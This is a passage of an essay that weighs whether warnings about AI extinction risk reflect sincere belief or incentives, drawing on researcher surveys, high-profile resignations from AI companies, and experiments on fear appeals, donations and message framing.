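Answers also depend on how the question is worded. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes four versions of the extinction question. In 2023, the share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance ranged from 38% to 51% depending on the version they saw. The median for the plainest version seems to have doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% by the end of 2024, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when the share answering 10% or more rises from, say, 48% to just over half.

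AI Impacts has received grants from Open Philanthropy and from Jaan Tallinn's fund. Most of its survey respondents haven't, so this money could affect the results only through which questions the team asks and how it presents the answers.

Some well-informed people with no stake in the issue are much less worried about AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Months of discussion barely changed either group's estimates. Superforecasters' reputations depend on accuracy, so this is decent evidence that people with no incentive to be alarmed are less alarmed. But superforecasters have since done badly on AI questions. They gave a 2.3%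 chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened. The specialists' estimate of 8.6% was also far too low.

### The survey of 59 safety leaders

In February 2026, organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees about the chance of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Fifty-nine people let the organisers publish their answers. The median was 25% and the mean 34%.

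| Group | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, October 2023 | 16.2% | 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | 18% | 10% |
| Attendees at the safety summit, February 2026 | 34% | 25% |
| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk | 50.5% | About 50% |

The gap could mean that people who earn a living from AI safety exaggerate the danger, but it could also reflect differences between the questions. The summit question had a deadline and covered every cause, including nuclear war.

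*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a good reason to hesitate before attributing high estimates of the risk to funding. It reports that the Harvard audience's mean estimate, taken before an event about the risk, was about three times that of the AI researchers. Most of the audience presumably had no grant to protect, but they were interested enough in the subject to attend, and that interest may explain their higher estimates.

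Career choices can have the same selection effect. Suppose that of 1,000 researchers, 500 put the risk below 10%, 350 put it between 10% and 25%, and 150 put it higher. If 1 in 500 of the least worried group, 1 in 50 of the middle group and 1 in 10 of the most worried group go into AI safety, that makes 1, 7 and 15 people. The median estimate is then about 10% among all 1,000 researchers but above 25% among the 23 in AI safety, even though money has not changed anyone's mind.

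The summit's organisers acknowledged that their sample was skewed. One commenter made a more serious criticism, saying that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, recommended essays by prominent members of that group, and then reported what "leaders" believed. An organiser replied that many respondents had probably answered before reading the essays.

Selection doesn't show whether AI safety researchers or other AI researchers are closer to the truth. Safety researchers may know things that others don't because they study the danger full-time, but they may also have heard the same arguments from the same people for years.

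Some of the other answers at the summit fit poorly with the theory that grants drive opinion. Respondents leaned slightly towards spending less on the risk of AI escaping human control, the field's traditional concern, and only 15% chose technical safety research among the areas that most needed more money. Attendees who wrote essays for the meeting broadly agreed that the field lacked talented people more than funding, which a group intent on protecting its grants would be unlikely to say. However, the areas respondents did favour included advocacy and policy, where some of them probably work, and several may have thought the question was about how to divide a fixed budget.

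### Daniel Kokotajlo's shares

Surveys cost nothing to answer. Giving up money is a costly signal, and several AI researchers have done that, or have been ready to.

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 because he no longer trusted it to handle very powerful AI responsibly. The company asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused, as he did, risked losing shares they had already earned. Alexander puts his shares at $2 million. In June 2024 the *New York Times* put them at about $1.7 million, which was most of what he owned. Both figures presumably came from Kokotajlo, since OpenAI's shares weren't publicly traded.

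He didn't lose the money in the end. After journalists reported on the agreements in May 2024, OpenAI said it wouldn't take back anyone's vested shares. This hardly weakens the evidence from his refusal, because he couldn't have known it when he refused. He was prepared to give up the money to stay free to criticise OpenAI. An employee who thought the company was merely badly run might also have wanted that freedom, but few would have risked nearly everything they owned for it.

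Kokotajlo has since become well known. He founded the AI Futures Project, which published "AI 2027", a widely read scenario in which AI eventually exterminates humanity, as Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* describes. His fame brings invitations, donations and influence, and it now depends on his continuing to sound alarmed. When he resigned in early 2024, however, he gave up a well-paid job and perhaps $1.7 million for a career that didn't exist yet. His resignation is good evidence of what he believed then, but weaker evidence of how he would react today to evidence that the danger was small.

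### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026 and wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that he accused them of playing down how powerful their systems would become. Companies using danger as advertising would instead play up that power.

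Alexander says Coxon was "likely" giving up millions of dollars in shares but doesn't explain how he knows, and the sum is uncertain. NDTV reported that Coxon left before his shares had vested, meaning he hadn't worked long enough to own them. He therefore gave up future pay, as anyone who leaves a job does, whereas Kokotajlo had risked something he already owned. But Coxon left about ten weeks before Anthropic sold its shares to the public, at a price that made many of its employees rich. Most people who leave an AI company can also get similar pay from a competitor, which is harder for someone who has publicly accused two of the biggest AI companies of recklessness.

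Politicians, major news organisations and the singer Sheryl Crow all reacted with alarm to Coxon's resignation, according to Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. He may have wanted the attention, but he couldn't have counted on it. Alex Turner, who had worked at Google DeepMind on how to stop AI from killing everyone, had left in June without causing a comparable stir. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* mentions him only because he endorsed Coxon's warning. It also mentions Jonathan Richard Schwarz, who left DeepMind after seven years and says he turned down offers from other AI companies. If few people who leave get much attention, the hope of getting it is a poor reason to give up a fortune.

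Attention can still affect how people phrase warnings and how reporters repeat them. Coxon said that people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". Minutes later Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, agreed with him and put the chance of extinction above 10% within the next ten years, or by 2036. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article combined the two into a chance of more than 10% "this decade", which nobody quoted in the article had said.

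Hubinger kept his job, and so did most people who share his view. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, said in a series of filmed interviews that he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. That may well be true, but it is also a very convenient belief for somebody with a large salary. Because worried people can stay for this reason, staying at an AI company is weak evidence that a person isn't worried. His colleague Mary Phuong told viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her.

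The interviews come from Palisade Research, a non-profit that warns about AI, and show how selection can skew a set of opinions even when everyone is candid. Smartmania reports that Palisade approached people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were the most likely to accept, and that it had released 12 of the 22 interviews it filmed. Palisade acknowledges that the interviews aren't representative. One of the twelve is with Geoffrey Irving, who puts the chance of extinction at about 50%. He also leads Resolution, which received Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant. The grant gives him a reason to stay worried, but a funder committing $160 million to the problem was also unlikely to choose someone who thought it was trivial.

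People who leave AI companies don't always fear extinction either. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which is as critical of the industry as Coxon is. She told Scripps News that predictions of extinction are too vague to prove or disprove.

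## Experiments on what alarming messages do

Many of the allegations about AI safety assume that frightening people brings in donations, votes or customers. Coxon's warning spread quickly, but that doesn't show whether it had any of these effects, because people who saw it differ in too many ways from people who didn't. Experiments avoid this problem by choosing at random who gets the frightening message, so later differences between the groups probably come from the message.

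A fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade people by scaring them. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles, covering 27,372 people in 248 separate samples. In each experiment, one group saw more frightening material than the other, and the researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. About four-fifths of the samples concerned health, including smoking, HIV and cancer.

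On average, the frightening material moved people 0.29 standard deviations in the direction the message recommended, which is a small effect. The average person who saw the frightening version ended up further in that direction than about 61% of the comparison group. If the material had no effect, that figure would be 50%.

Alarming messages worked about twice as well (0.43 against 0.21) when they also told people that they could do something about the danger, or that doing it would help. These figures come from different studies, so other differences between the studies might explain the gap. Some experiments varied both the fear and the advice, with mixed results. In a smoking experiment, frightening advertisements had almost no effect on people's intentions when the advice was weak (−0.01) and a large effect when it was strong (0.81). In an exercise experiment, fear worked very well alone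 (1.42) but not when the message added that readers were capable of exercising (−0.11), though each comparison involved only 40 people.

Very frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones in the 21 samples that allowed a fair comparison (a difference of −0.05, with a plausible range from −0.34 to 0.24). An advocate who switches from "AI could do serious harm" to "AI will kill everyone" may therefore gain nothing, although 21 samples are too few to be sure.

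Messages that stressed only how severe the danger was changed attitudes and intentions, but their effect on behaviour was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Messages that also stressed the reader's own risk did change behaviour. Fear also worked better for one-time actions, such as getting vaccinated, than for habits people had to keep up. This should help a charity seeking a single donation or a firm trying to sell one antivirus program.

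Tannenbaum and colleagues couldn't test whether people resist a frightening message when its source stands to profit from it. Most of the studies gave too little detail about the source, and many fear appeals are public service announcements.

### Donations and calls to politicians

The best evidence that alarming messages raise money is a field experiment in Miller and Krosnick's *Threat as a Motivator of Political Activism* (2004). A lobbying organisation sent potential donors one of three letters. One warned of policy changes the readers would dislike, another described opportunities for changes they would welcome, and the third did neither. Only the threatening letter increased the number of donations.

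These were real gifts, not survey answers. But more donations don't always mean more money, since 130 gifts of $35 raise less than 100 gifts of $50. Mann, Arceneaux and Nickerson also point out that the hopeful letter did better at getting people to contact the president.

*Do Negatively Framed Messages Motivate Political Participation?* reports four field experiments. In three, callers asked people by phone to contact elected officials. Laboratory experiments had suggested that people would respond more to a policy's bad consequences than to its good ones, but the researchers found little sign of this in what people did. An advocacy group may therefore have much more reason to sound alarming when it wants money than when it wants its supporters to call Congress.

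Even if the frightening letter always raised more money, that wouldn't show why a group sends it. A group that sincerely believes AI may kill everyone needs donations as much as a cynical group does, so both would choose the letter that raises more.

### Intentions are easier to change than behaviour

Researchers who study fear appeals often ask people what they intend to do, because tracking what they actually do is expensive. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear generally improved people's attitudes and intentions. Only one article measured behaviour. In that study, people saw a flipchart about tetanus with or without a frightening message, and the frightening version made no difference to how many got vaccinated.

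People are also poor judges of what will persuade them. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes a trial with the protest group Extinction Rebellion. People had told the researchers they would respond best to gentle, polite messages about the climate. But when the researchers tested different advertisements on more than 350,000 Facebook users, the most effective ones used urgent instructions and pictures of damage such as floods. The sample was huge and the trial measured what people did, though clicking on an advertisement takes almost no effort. The urgent advertisements also told people what to do, so fear may not be the only reason they worked.

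An experiment on computer security is more relevant to the charge that alarm sells protection. In *When information security depends on font size*, nearly 1,500 people in five groups saw different versions of a security message. The most prominent and threatening version made people more afraid and more inclined to protect themselves than the least prominent and threatening one. However, the version people saw accounted for only about 2% of the variation in either measure.

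A seller can still profit from an effect that small. If a more alarming web page persuades one more visitor in every hundred to buy a $50 program, a million visitors bring in an extra $500,000. The experiment doesn't show that this would happen, because it measured whether people intended to protect themselves, not whether they would pay to do so.

### Extinction compared with other AI harms

Talk of extinction seems to be a poor way to mobilise the public. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about one of eleven harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act. On the lab's index, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. The index is more useful for ranking the harms than for estimating how many people would act, since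 a score of 100 can't mean that everyone was ready to.

By the end of the trial, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. A signature is better evidence than a stated intention, but the total doesn't show which harm persuaded people to sign, or how many would have signed without reading anything.

Reading about AI in warfare made people more concerned about extinction than reading about extinction did. This may be because people can picture how a weapon kills, while many accounts of extinction don't explain how it would happen. People who felt angry were more willing to act, but people who felt anxious were not. These emotions weren't randomly assigned, so people already inclined to protest may have been quicker to get angry.

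An earlier test with 1,063 respondents, reported in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), also ranked existential risk last, in every demographic group. But messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people in that test, while jobs were only a middling topic in the British trial. The two tests used different messages and measures, and the news can also affect results. During the British trial, for example, a scandal over fake nude images produced by xAI's chatbot Grok made participants angrier about child safety. The finding that extinction is a weak message therefore looks more reliable than any claim about which message works best.

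The people who ran these tests, like the Seismic Foundation, would benefit if campaigners decided that their current messages were failing. Some of the people behind *From Catastrophic to Concrete* work for advocacy groups. Social Change Lab had asked donors on the platform Manifund for $52,750 to test messages about AI, including money for a workshop with campaigners. But two teams reached the same result about extinction, and one of them registered its plans before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick a convenient result afterwards.

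These results suggest that advocacy groups seeking only public support should talk about electricity bills and polluted water instead of human extinction. Groups that keep talking about extinction may believe the risk is real, may not know that the message works poorly, or may be trying to persuade big donors. A trial with ordinary British adults is weak evidence of what would persuade Dustin Moskovitz or Jaan Tallinn to donate.

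### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Critics often claim that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harm AI is already doing, which would suit the companies responsible for it. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first involved 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had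 rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

If the critics were right, people who read about extinction would have been less worried about present harms than the control group was. The table shows how their ratings differed from the control group's.

| Rating of AI's present harms | First experiment to ask | Third experiment |
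|---|---|---|
| How capable AI is of causing them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| How likely they are within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| How great their impact would be (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 points supports the critics. Hoes and Gilardi planned to test 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and after they corrected for that number, the fall narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It did not appear when they asked the same question in the larger third experiment. The rise of 0.18 in the first row is the only difference in the table that clearly remained significant after the correction. In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

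When Hoes announced the result on social media, she contrasted present threats with "sci-fi doom", so she doesn't seem to have wanted to defend people who warn about extinction. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* calls that phrase obnoxious but points out that any bias she had probably ran against the finding, which makes it more credible.

The experiments address only part of the critics' complaint. A person can worry about two things at once, but parliamentary committees have limited time and newspapers have limited space, so they have to choose. Companies might therefore still distract lawmakers even if they don't distract voters. Participants also read five headlines on a single occasion, which is different from hearing about extinction for three years. Repeated warnings might have a larger effect, or people might start to ignore them.

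### Whether danger makes an AI product more attractive

The same experiments give some support to the first step of the claim that warnings advertise AI. People who read about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing it, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. But customers pay for a model that can write software or answer emails, and someone who thinks AI could destroy humanity may still doubt that it can do either. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants how capable AI was of producing benefits and published their data, so anyone could check whether the frightening headlines also made people think AI was more useful.

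There is evidence from outside AI that a warning can make a product more appealing. The psychologists Brad Bushman and Angela Stack reported in *Forbidden Fruit Versus Tainted Fruit* (1996) that warning labels made violent television programmes more attractive. The "forbidden fruit" theory is that people want what they are told to avoid, while the rival "tainted fruit" theory is that a warning puts people off by telling them the product is harmful.

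The comparison with AI is imperfect, however. Many viewers enjoy violence and learn from a warning that a programme contains it. A bank may want a powerful AI model, but not one that might attack another company's computers. Bushman and Stack also measured how much people wanted to watch, and a television programme costs a viewer far less than an AI contract costs a bank.

An online experiment by the economist Abel Brodeur and two colleagues comes closer to studying AI's customers. It showed people positive or negative messages about AI and the environment. The positive messages made people keener on household appliances that use AI, while the negative ones increased support for regulation. This fits the common view that praise sells products and criticism leads to regulation. But unlike a warning about extinction, a message about AI's energy use doesn't imply that AI is powerful, so the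 experiment can't settle whether extinction warnings help sell AI.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment on whether calling an AI product dangerous makes buyers or investors think it is more capable, so the most familiar allegation has not been tested directly.

Such a test wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could recruit people who choose software for their employers and show them all the same description, price and test results for an AI model. One group would see nothing else. A second would also read that the developer considered the model dangerous and was limiting access to it, and a third would read an ordinary boast that it was the most capable model on the market. Everyone would rate how well the model would do routine office work, then receive $100 to keep or spend on using the model. The researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of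 detecting a rise from 50% to 55% in the share who spent the money.

If the allegation is correct, the warning should increase both the ratings and the spending. It might instead increase the ratings but reduce the spending, because managers don't want to be blamed if a dangerous product goes wrong. If the group that reads the boast spends just as much as the group that reads the warning, a company has little commercial reason to frighten people, since fear can also lead to regulation.

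Investors would need a separate experiment, because they might welcome signs of a powerful model even if the warning made customers nervous. Professional fund managers could read an invented AI company's announcements, with or without the warning, and then estimate what the company is worth. Their answers might differ from how they would invest, though, because none of their own money would be at stake.

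An AI company could test the warning on its own customers much more cheaply by showing it to half of the visitors to its product page and comparing sales. If a company had done this before issuing a public warning, its records would also be evidence that it knew how the warning affected sales, which an outside experiment can't provide.
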